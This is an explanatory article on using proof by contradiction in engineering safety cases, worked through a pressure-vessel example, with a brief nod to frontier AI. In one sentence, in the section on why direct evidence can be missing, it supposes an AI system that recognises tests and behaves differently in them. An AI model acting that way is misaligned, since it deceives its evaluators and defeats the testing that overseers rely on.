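# Proof by contradiction in safety cases

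## Safety cases, indirect proof and the lack of direct evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes it, reviewers examine it, and a company board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. The nuclear, aviation, rail, oil and gas, medical and defence industries use safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the response to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explores their use for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

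In most safety cases, the argument runs from tests and analyses of the system to the conclusion that it is safe enough. When nobody can test for a harm directly, a safety case can instead use proof by contradiction. Its authors assume that the harm occurs, derive something that conflicts with well-supported premises, and conclude that the harm does not occur. A premise is a statement that an argument relies on but does not prove.

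### The parts of a safety case

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. "Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" and covers security and other properties as well as safety. The claim states the property at issue, the evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and behaviour in tests, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. Rushby regards the explicit argument as the main advance over older guidelines, which list the evidence a developer must produce but don't record why it is enough. A substantial argument breaks its top claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

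Hawkins gives the small example of an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Notes beside the claim define the pump as the device in a particular design document, routine use as use that follows the user's guide, and "adequately safe" as meaning that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The claim then splits into one subclaim for each hazard in the pump's hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A record of tests in which the pump cut off at its maximum dose could be evidence for the subclaim about low blood sugar.

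Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British firm Adelard, each block links a claim to its subclaims with a written justification. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain reasoning and circles contain references to evidence. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, warns that a tidy diagram proves nothing by itself.

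A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The "unless" clause is the defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, so that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. For the insulin pump, reports of overdoses would rebut the safety claim, a faulty flow meter in the test laboratory would undermine the evidence, and a hazard missing from the log would undercut the inference. Usage varies a little, and *Assurance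 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of assurance case, applies "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for the confidence required. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an open defeater under the Assurance 2.0 approach leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it up to the top.

The developer bears the burden of proof. By convention, according to Buhl and colleagues, a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Safety cases have not always met this standard. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins connects this with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that authors who presume a system is safe look for supporting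 evidence and tend to ignore whatever contradicts it. An argument by contradiction at least starts by presuming the system is unsafe, although its authors still hope to refute that presumption.

### Proof by contradiction

An example from arithmetic shows the method. To prove that there is no smallest positive fraction, suppose there is one and call it *q*. Then *q*/2 is a smaller positive fraction, which contradicts the choice of *q* as the smallest, so there is no smallest positive fraction. Nobody could have established this by inspecting fractions one at a time, since there are infinitely many. The proof relies on the premise that half of any positive fraction is a smaller positive fraction, and anyone who rejected that premise could reject the conclusion.

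A proof by contradiction in a safety case starts by assuming that the unacceptable impact occurs. This impact is the harm, defined in advance, that the case must rule out. The next step is to identify the harm's necessary conditions, which are the things that would have to be true if it occurred. If the evidence shows that one of these conditions fails, the harm does not occur.

A variant of Hawkins's pump could accept only sealed cartridges, each holding less insulin than the smallest dangerous dose. If this pump gave a patient a dangerous overdose from a single cartridge, more insulin would have left the cartridge than it contained, which is impossible. An engineer can reach this conclusion by measuring cartridges and consulting the medical literature, without giving anyone an overdose or running the pump's software.

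The engineer's premises are more open to error than the mathematician's. A nurse might fit two cartridges in quick succession, or a child might react badly to a dose that an adult tolerates. Rushby distinguishes deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive steps, in which they support it strongly but leave room for error. The step from the contradiction to the denial of the harm is deductive, as its formal derivation shows. The weakness lies in the support for the premises, which comes from measurement and experience and is inductive, like the rest of engineering evidence.

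### Why direct evidence can be missing

Direct evidence is observation of the claimed property itself, such as the system's failure rate in representative use. Engineers who can collect enough of it have little need for an indirect argument, but several things can prevent them from collecting enough.

Some harms can happen only once. An explosion that ignited the atmosphere would leave nobody to record the result or run a second trial, so a failure rate could not be estimated from repeated observations. Other harms could recur, but testers may not cause them just to measure how often they occur. In an illustrative safety case for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues treat a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Measuring that rate directly would require waiting for such events to happen.

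A system's behaviour under test may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a prediction from test data holds only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in operation. The reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to use a prediction for one environment to predict reliability in another. In ordinary software the mismatch is an accident of the test design, but an AI system that recognised tests and behaved differently in them would make it systematic, and further tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

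Then there is plain rarity. Here one can calculate how far testing reaches.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). If λ were as high as 3/*n*, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand hours without a failure, the tester can claim a rate below about one failure in 333 hours. To claim a rate below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

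One failure per billion hours is a real limit, set for catastrophic failure conditions in civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as probably the most frequently quoted figure of its kind. The limit is not excessive, because a critical system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and every aircraft carries many critical systems.

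Two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the standard case that testing cannot reach such levels. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see it fail once. Their requirement is ten times as strict as one failure per billion hours, which lengthens the test, but a failure-free run long enough for 95% confidence would take three times as long as the average wait.

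Butler and Finelli also went through the obvious ways to shorten the wait:

- **More copies.** With 10,000 copies on test the wait falls to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten.
- **Faster tests.** A system that receives one input a day, and that a tester can check at a tenth of a second per input, needs only 1.32 years. A digital flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to squeeze out.
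- **Extrapolation from debugging.** Engineers can plot how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. Even on the assumption that the curve holds all the way down, the last bug that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to show itself.

The third result arises because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the ones that almost never do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

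Computers have become much faster since 1993, which helps with the first two shortcuts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. Other doubts then limit what the testing can show, such as whether the software that runs the tests is trustworthy and whether the check on each answer is correct. They thought the basic message of their earlier paper still held. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar tension in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but elsewhere recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability in this way.

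The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini adds a Bayesian calculation, which updates an observer's prior belief using the data. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. To give even odds on a billion hours, such an observer must therefore have already seen a billion hours without failure. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must in effect believe before the test that the system will last a million hours. That belief needs a scientific basis other than the test.

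According to Rushby, aviation builds confidence in an aircraft type in stages. Flight tests before certification may supply about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make a hundred million to a billion flights over their service life. At the start, certifiers need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. A clean record from those months then supports confidence in the next, larger set of flights. This procedure works for an industry that can survive an early failure and learn from it, but not for a harm that can happen only once, because even the first stage would risk that harm.

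### Lack of evidence of harm and evidence that harm is absent

A clean test record is easy to misread. A system that meets the limit of one failure per billion hours would almost certainly run for 1,000 hours without failing. A system that fails once in 10,000 hours, 100,000 times too often, would also do so about 90% of the time. A record of 1,000 hours without a failure is therefore only a lack of evidence of harm, and it does little to show which of the two systems was tested.

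An observation is evidence that harm is absent if it would probably have come out differently had the harm been real. An empty alarm log is such evidence if the alarm was on and would have sounded, but not if someone had switched it off. Failure-free testing also becomes evidence once it is long enough that a dangerous system would very probably have failed.

An argument by contradiction must supply evidence of absence. It has to identify something that would be true if the unacceptable impact occurred, and then show that this is false. In the cartridge example, the evidence is a measured volume that is incompatible with the overdose. Reporting only that no patient had yet received an overdose would not contradict the assumption of harm.

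Such an argument also aims at a different kind of conclusion from a test. Littlewood and Strigini drew the distinction in 2011 for software: work that avoids bugs or proves their absence is evidence that the program may be perfect, and it does not establish any particular failure rate above zero. Rushby shows what this is worth over a long service life. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no fault at all, and *f* the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of *n* flights without failure is then

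*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^*n*.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights *n* grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. If engineers can justify a *p* of 0.99, the chance of a failure-free service life is at least 99%, however many flights the fleet makes.

The argument then depends entirely on the justification of *p*. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about how much a proof could contribute to it. People and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though better techniques can reduce them. Littlewood and Strigini saw a more serious problem in that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the product itself may not match that description.

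## The logical structure of the argument

A factory keeps water under pressure in a steel vessel, and its safety case must show that the vessel does not burst in service. A burst is the unacceptable impact, written U. The engineers rely on three premises:

- P1: The vessel bursts only if the pressure inside it exceeds 40 bar.
- P2: The pump delivers at most 16 bar.
- P3: The pump is the only source of pressure in the vessel.

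The proof by contradiction starts from the assumption that the vessel bursts. By P1, the pressure inside it then exceeded 40 bar. By P3, all of that pressure came from the pump, and by P2 the pump delivers no more than 16 bar, so the pressure stayed at or below 16 bar. No pressure can be both above 40 bar and at most 16 bar, so if the three premises are true, the vessel does not burst.

### The general form

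With any number of premises, the form is:

P1, …, Pn, U ⊢ ⊥

therefore P1, …, Pn ⊢ ¬U

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ means "not". In the top line, U is a temporary assumption alongside the premises. It no longer appears to the left of ⊢ in the bottom line, and logicians say the argument has discharged it. The premises remain, so the conclusion holds only if they do.

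Safety arguments usually reach the contradiction through a single necessary condition, C:

U → C

¬C

therefore ¬U

By contraposition, "if U then C" implies "if not C then not U", so the engineers rule out U by showing that C is false. For the vessel, C is "the pressure exceeded 40 bar". P1 links U to C, and P2 and P3 together rule out C.

The argument depends on the words "only if" in P1. Suppose the manufacturer instead guarantees that the vessel will burst at any pressure above 40 bar, perhaps because it is meant to give way before the pipes do. High pressure is then sufficient for a burst but may not be necessary. The vessel might also burst at 10 bar, so a pump limit of 16 bar does not prove that it will hold. The engineers need a guarantee that the vessel holds at every pressure up to 40 bar. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because people summarise both as "it bursts at 40 bar".

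P1 and P2 must also refer to the same quantity. If P1 refers to the pressure on the vessel wall at any instant and P2 to the pump's steady output, a valve slamming shut could cause a brief pressure spike in the water without violating P2. Both statements could then be true, even though their wording is contradictory.

When a harm has several necessary conditions, the author can rule it out by refuting whichever condition is easiest to refute. If a burst required both high pressure and a blocked drain, showing that the drain was clear would be enough. But if a harm can occur in several alternative ways, the author has to refute them all, because if U entails "C1 or C2", ruling out C1 still leaves C2 possible.

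### Negative conclusions and unknown mechanisms

Mathematicians disagree about proof by contradiction. Intuitionists count a statement as proved only when someone can supply a construction for it. They reject one version of the method because it depends on the principle that every statement is either true or false, which they do not accept in general.

*Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), a post by the mathematician Andrej Bauer on the blog Mathematics and Computation, distinguishes two rules that look alike. The first, which Bauer calls proof of negation, proves "not φ" by assuming φ and deriving an absurdity. Classical and intuitionistic logic both accept it. The second, proof by contradiction in the strict sense, proves φ by assuming "not φ" and deriving an absurdity. That derivation establishes only "not not φ". Getting from there to φ requires cancelling the two negations,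 a step that intuitionists do not accept in general.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational is a proof of negation, because "irrational" means "not rational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* explains that, for intuitionists, a proof of "not A" is a construction that turns any hypothetical proof of A into a contradiction. The engineers' derivation has this form, because it derives an impossible pressure from the assumption that a burst occurs.

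"The vessel does not burst" is a negative claim, so even an intuitionist would accept the final step. An intuitionist would also accept contraposition in the direction that engineers use, from "if U then C" to "if not C then not U". Bauer notes in a comment on Mathematics and Computation that only the reverse direction can fail for an intuitionist. The nLab, an online reference work on mathematics, calls the rule that intuitionists accept "refutation by contradiction", but most mathematicians use "proof by contradiction" for both this rule and the one that intuitionists reject. Since the rule used in the safety case is uncontroversial, a critic has to attack the premises or the derivation.

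The distinction would matter if the engineers wanted to prove a positive claim, such as that at least one of the vessel's protective devices always works. They might assume that none does and derive a contradiction. A classical logician would conclude that at least one does, without knowing which. An intuitionist would want to know which one. The maintenance crew would also want to know, because they have to keep that device working.

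The argument about the vessel has a similar gap, because P2 gives the pump's limit but no reason for it. The motor might stall at 16 bar, a bypass inside the pump might open, or an electronic controller might cut the power. The derivation is the same in each case, and a test certificate could support P2 without anyone opening the pump. This is useful when engineers know a reliable limit on a system but do not understand how the system works inside. It is a drawback when the system changes. A technician who replaces the controller may remove the limit, and nothing in the derivation shows that the limit depends on the controller. There is therefore reason to record the mechanism in a safety case, even though the proof does not require it.

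### Two ways to break the example

Suppose an operator closes the valves on both sides of the full vessel, and the sun warms it. Water expands as it warms and barely compresses, so each degree can add a few bar to the pressure of water trapped in steel. A rise of ten or twenty degrees can take the pressure from 16 bar to more than 40 bar. The pump has stayed within its limit and the vessel has not weakened, so P1 and P2 are true, but P3 is false because heat has become a second source of pressure.

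Corrosion can also make the argument fail, by making P1 false. The pressure a thin-walled vessel can hold is roughly proportional to its wall thickness. If rust evenly removes 60% of the wall, the bursting pressure falls from 40 bar to 16 bar, and the pump alone can burst the vessel. P2 and P3 are still true. P1 may have been true when the vessel left the factory, so a premise about a physical object needs a date or an inspection interval.

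In both stories, someone who knew about valves or rust would immediately see a problem that an expert in logic could miss even after checking every line of the derivation.

### Checking consistency and relevance

Any conclusion follows from premises that contradict each other. Suppose the engineers add a fourth premise, taken from a maintenance record, that technicians regularly use the same pump to test the vessel at 25 bar. This contradicts P2. It follows from P2 that either the pump delivers at most 16 bar or the vessel can never burst, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The maintenance record rules out the first part, so it follows that the vessel can never burst. Replacing "the vessel can never burst" with "the vessel will burst tomorrow" gives an equally valid proof of the opposite.

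This danger is greatest when a computer searches for the proof. Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, turned proofs found by a theorem-proving program into safety cases. They mainly wanted to expose accidental inconsistencies, which such a program could use to build "logically correct but vacuous proofs". Their premises came partly from a general theory of the domain, such as the rules of arithmetic, and partly from assumptions that a safety engineer had written separately. They thought this separation made an inconsistency between the two substantially more likely. Checking each step of the finished proof would not reveal the inconsistency, because each step follows correctly from the one before.

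We can show that premises are consistent by describing one possible situation in which all of them are true. For example, P1, P2 and P3 are all true if a sound vessel runs at 10 bar with its valves open and no other source of pressure. Once the maintenance record is added as a premise, no possible situation makes all the premises true. Describing a situation shows only that the premises could be true of the actual factory, not that they are. If the premises are written in a formal language, software can do much of the consistency checking.

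The contradiction must also depend on U, the assumption of a burst. An author can check this by removing U and seeing whether the contradiction remains. In the original argument it disappears, because a pressure of at most 16 bar conflicts only with the pressure above 40 bar that a burst requires. With the maintenance record included, the contradiction between 16 and 25 bar remains, so it does not show that a burst is impossible. This check overlaps with the check for consistency, since consistent premises cannot yield a contradiction without U. It is still useful because tracing one derivation line by line is easier than searching a long list of premises for hidden conflicts.

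The same tracing shows which premises the conclusion depends on. Basir and colleagues marked which hypotheses a proof had used and which it had left unused, so that reviewers could concentrate on the used ones. In the vessel argument, all three premises are necessary. Without P1 the vessel might be weak, without P2 the pump might be strong, and without P3 the pressure might come from elsewhere. If a derivation seems to work without one of them, an engineer should suspect a missing step.

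An author can also produce an irrelevant contradiction by defining the harm too narrowly. Suppose the safety case defined U as a burst "during normal operation" and normal operation as operation below 40 bar by a vessel in good condition. P1 alone would then refute U, and the pump would not matter. The proof would be correct, but people near the vessel also want protection from the bursts that this definition excludes.

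### Is the list of routes complete?

The original argument omitted heated water and corrosion. The engineers could repair it by listing three routes to a burst: too much pressure from the pump, too much pressure from heat, and a weakened wall. They would then assume a burst by each route in turn and derive a contradiction. A relief valve might rule out overheating, and regular measurements of the wall might rule out weakening. But the repaired argument needs a new premise, that every burst happens by one of these three routes.

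Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* examines the same problem in ordinary safety cases. A typical case argues that engineers have managed all hazards because they looked for hazards adequately and managed every one they found. The step is inductive, because an accident caused by an overlooked hazard would refute the conclusion but neither premise. Changing the premise about the search to "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive. As Graydon points out, this only moves the induction, because the stronger premise can be supported only by the quality of the search.

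An argument can also divide the possibilities by numerical value instead of by cause. Let *p* be the pressure in the vessel at some moment, and let *s* be the vessel's strength, meaning the pressure at which it would burst in its condition at that moment. A burst requires *p* ≥ *s*. For any value between the two limits, say 30 bar, every burst involves either a pressure of at least 30 bar or a strength of at most 30 bar, because if *p* were below 30 and *s* above 30, *p* would be less than *s* and the vessel would hold. This is true whatever caused the pressure or the weakness.

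The engineers can then try to rule out each half without relying on a list of causes. A relief valve that opens at 20 bar limits the pressure from pumps, sunlight and sources nobody has thought of, provided that it opens and releases water fast enough. Measurements of the wall can detect thinning whether rust or abrasion caused it, although they may miss a crack. The premises still depend on experience, as Graydon's point would suggest, but engineers can test the valve and the measuring method, so these premises are easier to support than the claim that a list of causes is complete.

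When only a list of causes is available, its author has to defend the list. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) requires a written justification for every step that divides a claim, including why it is necessary and sufficient to consider only the listed hazards. His standard for the whole case is indefeasibility, a concept from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would cause the people who hold the belief to withdraw it. Since nobody can survey all possible information, Rushby requires only that they cannot imagine any that would change their minds.

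One objection is that nobody can know they have thought of every "unknown unknown". Rushby answers that the demand is valuable because it is hard to meet, and that it obliges the authors to argue that they have thought of everything. This gives reviewers a good reason to look for trapped water before approving the vessel. However, failing to find more routes does not prove that there are none, so the argument still assumes that the authors have thought of them all.

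A record without accidents does not show that the list was complete either. Rushby cites Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true only by luck. Similarly, if a factory's operators never happened to close both valves on a hot day, the vessel would not burst, but the argument that it could not burst would still be wrong.

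### Which statement to reject

Even a correct derivation from U and the premises shows only that they cannot all be true. For the vessel, it establishes

¬(U ∧ P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3),

where ∧ means "and". The engineers reject U because they accept the premises. Someone who accepted U, P1 and P2 could use the same derivation to reject P3. Accident investigators reason in this direction. If the vessel has burst, the remains of the wall are sound and the pump still delivers no more than 16 bar, the pressure must have come from another source.

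According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. A physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on other theories, on the instruments and on assumptions about the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or something else the prediction depends on is wrong, but not which.

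Astronomers faced much the same conflict between prediction and observation with Uranus and Mercury, and in neither case could they tell from the conflict alone what to give up. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from the Newtonian calculation, and some astronomers again proposed an unseen planet. This time there was none, and Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory explained the orbit.

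Safety case authors face the same choice and have an interest in rejecting U. To justify rejecting it, they need to support each premise without assuming that the vessel is safe. Tests of similar vessels to destruction could support P1, bench measurements could support P2, and a survey of the pipes and heat sources could support P3. An engineer who accepted P3 because the vessel had never burst would be reasoning in a circle, since the argument is supposed to establish the absence of bursts.

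The support for the premises must also outweigh any reason to expect the harm. If a vessel of the same design burst last year in another factory, the derivation becomes a reason to re-examine the premises. Each premise is also somewhat uncertain, so an argument with many premises warrants more caution than one with few.

### Writing the argument in GSN and CAE

Both notations can represent the argument without any new symbols. GSN calls its claims goals, its descriptions of reasoning strategies and its references to evidence solutions. For the vessel, the parts could go in these places:

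| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| "The vessel does not burst in service" | Top goal | Top claim |
| Derivation of the contradiction | Strategy | Argument |
| P1, P2 and P3 | Supporting goals | Subclaims |
| Destruction tests, pump measurements, survey of pipes and heat sources | Solutions | Evidence |
| Reasons that the premises are consistent and the routes complete | Further supporting goals | Side claim |
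| Temporary assumption that the vessel bursts | Wording of the strategy | Wording of the argument |

The temporary assumption needs the most care because an assumption in GSN means something different. Under the SCSC standard, a GSN assumption, drawn as an oval marked with the letter A, is a statement that the author asserts without support, and it applies to the entire argument below it. If an author wrote "the vessel bursts" in that oval, as might seem natural, the diagram would claim that the vessel does not burst in circumstances where it does. The burst would be an accepted fact for every goal below, which is the opposite of what the author intends.

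The simplest solution is to use contraposition and not state U separately. P1 becomes the goal "If the vessel bursts, the pressure inside it has exceeded 40 bar". The burst then appears only in the "if" part, and an author can assert the whole sentence without asserting that part. The other supporting goal is "The pressure inside the vessel never exceeds 16 bar", with P2 and P3 below it. A reviewer can then read every box as something the author believes.

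To show the derivation itself in the diagram, an author can use a method from formal logic. *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs* (Basir, Fischer and Denney) gives a template for proving "if A then B". The upper goal is that the existing hypotheses entail "if A then B". The strategy is to assume A as a temporary hypothesis, and the lower goal is that the existing hypotheses together with A entail B. A justification (a GSN oval marked J) records that A is available for the proof of B. Once B is proved, the author discharges A, and the upper goal no longer depends on it.

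For the vessel, A is "the vessel bursts" and B is a contradiction. Logicians take "the vessel does not burst" to mean "if the vessel bursts, a contradiction follows", so the template needs no change. *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code* (Basir, 2010) also has templates specifically for negation. Putting the temporary hypothesis in a justification suits GSN's rules, because under the SCSC standard a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A GSN assumption would also apply to everything below that element, including goals unrelated to the burst.

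CAE presents the same risk in a different form. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat a claim that an author asserts as true without justification as an assumption. A free-standing claim box containing "the vessel bursts" would therefore look like an assumption of the safety case, so the supposition that it bursts belongs in the text of the argument. The five standard building blocks they use with CAE include "calculation or proof", for claims that can be computed or proved, which suits the step from the premises to the contradiction.

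CAE has a more obvious place for the checks on the premises. Each block can have a side claim, which justifies the step from the subclaims to the claim above. For the vessel, the side claim could state that the three premises are consistent and that no other route to a burst exists. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but they say a real safety case must state and justify them. In Rushby's reading, a GSN strategy describes how the argument proceeds but not why the subgoals are sufficient. A GSN author should therefore make the completeness of the routes a separate goal, so that reviewers can see it and ask for evidence.

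### Challenges in GSN version 3

Version 3 of GSN lets reviewers draw their objections on the diagram. The SCSC standard calls this the dialectic extension. A reviewer adds a goal or a solution and connects it to its target with a dashed arrow meaning "challenges". The target can be any element of the diagram or any link between elements, including another challenge. If the challenge succeeds, a cross over the target marks it as defeated.

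A reviewer who had found a report of water heating up in an isolated vessel could add the report as a solution and direct the arrow at P3. A survey showing severe thinning of the wall would count against P1. A challenge can also be a goal, such as "sunlight can raise the pressure above 40 bar", which is incomplete until the reviewer supports it with an argument and evidence. The guidance in the SCSC standard calls a challenge that is a goal a rebuttal, and one that cites evidence directly an undercutting. More commonly, an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, and the standard acknowledges that its own sections use the terms inconsistently.

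The standard also warns against challenging the wrong part of the diagram. A reviewer who suspects a missing route to a burst is objecting to the inference from the premises to the top goal, not to the pump's test certificate, which may be accurate. GSN treats the links from one goal to several supporting goals as a single inference, so the reviewer cannot challenge just one of them. The reviewer must instead challenge the strategy, and if the author has left it out, someone must add it first.

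The author can answer a challenge by challenging it in turn. If the report about heated water concerned a vessel with a different type of valve, the author could add evidence of this and remove the cross from P3. If nobody answers the challenge, the team must decide which other parts of the argument the defeat affects. The SCSC standard leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. It gives an example in which a goal loses one of three supporting goals and remains valid with weaker support.

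A proof by contradiction usually fails if one of its premises is defeated. The vessel argument needs all three premises, so defeating P3 removes the contradiction and leaves the top goal unsupported, although the vessel may still be safe. Installing a relief valve would not make P3 true, because heat would still be a source of pressure. The engineers would have to replace P2 and P3 with a new premise, that the valve keeps the pressure below 30 bar whatever its source, and then recheck the whole derivation.

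## How doubt about the premises passes to the conclusion

The pressure vessel's engineers can seldom be certain of a premise. They might be 99% sure that the wall holds up to 40 bar, 99% sure of the pump's limit and 99% sure that nothing else raises the pressure. Since the conclusion depends on all three premises, it is uncertain too. Probability logic, which the philosopher Ernest Adams helped to develop, sets a limit on how uncertain the conclusion can be.

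### Adding up the doubts

The doubt about a premise is the probability that it is false. If the premises P1, …, Pn together exclude the unacceptable impact U, then U can occur only if at least one of them is false. The probability of U is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false, which is at most the sum of the separate doubts:

P(U) ≤ P(¬P1) + … + P(¬Pn)

The sum can be too high because it counts a situation with two false premises twice, but it cannot be too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes (1966) and treats it as the starting point of Adams's theory.

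The bound is 3% for the vessel and 5% for an argument with five premises at 99% each. An author can also work backwards from a target. If the probability of harm must be at most 1 in 10,000 and the argument has five equally doubtful premises, each doubt can be at most 1 in 50,000. If repeated trials were the only support for a premise, engineers would need about 150,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 50,000. An indirect argument therefore improves on direct testing only if its premises are easier to support than its conclusion, for example because they follow from a well-established law of physics.

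The bound holds whether or not the premises are independent. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, avoided assuming independence because that assumption is itself inductive and they wanted to know what logic alone guarantees. In small arguments, assuming independence would change the result little. For five premises at 99%, the bound on the probability that at least one is false is 5%, and if the premises are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

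Adams and Levine also state that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the doubt about its conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises. A hundred such premises at 99% each therefore don't guarantee the conclusion a probability above zero. The lottery paradox is an extreme example. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. But the 1,000 premises that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

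A backup premise may not reduce the doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the vessel has two relief valves, either of which can keep the pressure below 40 bar, and the engineers are 99% sure of the wall and of each valve. The three doubts add up to 3%, but because the argument needs only one working valve, a refined bound from Adams and Levine gives each valve's doubt half weight, which reduces the total to 2%. The bound would also be 2% with a single valve. The second valve guarantees no improvement because both might come from the same faulty batch and stick on the same day. If the engineers can show that the valves fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the bound falls to 1.01%.

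### From a false premise to the harm

A false premise does not always lead to the harm. A pump that delivers 17 bar makes P2 false, but a sound vessel still holds. Let F mean that at least one premise is false. Since U cannot occur without F,

P(U) = P(F) × P(U | F),

where P(U | F) is the probability of the harm given that a premise is false. If P(F) is 3% and one in ten such cases ends in a burst, the probability of a burst is 0.3%. To justify the "one in ten", the engineers need evidence about what happens when premises fail, such as the wide margin between 16 and 40 bar.

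The wording of a premise affects this calculation. In standard logic, "if the vessel bursts, the pressure has exceeded 40 bar" is false only when the vessel has burst at 40 bar or less. The harm has therefore occurred whenever that premise is false, so all the doubt about the premise passes to the conclusion. "The wall holds at every pressure up to 40 bar" can be false without a burst, because the pressure may never reach the level at which the wall would fail.

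In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) use the same kind of product for systems that may contain design faults. A system with no critical fault does not suffer a critical failure, so the probability of failure on a given demand is the doubt that the system is free of faults multiplied by the probability that a faulty system fails on that demand. By their account, early nuclear regulators in effect took the first factor to be 1 and required extensive testing, typically to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that there were no faults, testing to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have been enough. Aviation rules seem to presume that a faulty system will fail. The doubt about faults would then have to be below one in a billion, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible.

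### Numerical confidence in safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby require a yes-or-no judgement that a safety case's argument is sound before they quantify confidence in it. They then offer two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims and side claim. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts, as in the bound above. The product method multiplies the confidences, which is exact if the claims are independent. They regard neither method as correct in general, but expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the two results.

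If three subclaims and a side claim each have 99% confidence, multiplying the confidences and subtracting the total doubt from 100% both give 96%. At 90% each, multiplying gives 66% and subtracting gives 60%. Confidence falls quickly as the argument grows. If each of the four claims rests on four more, and so on for four levels, the case rests on 256 items of evidence. Even at 99% confidence in each item, multiplying gives less than 8% and subtracting leaves no confidence.

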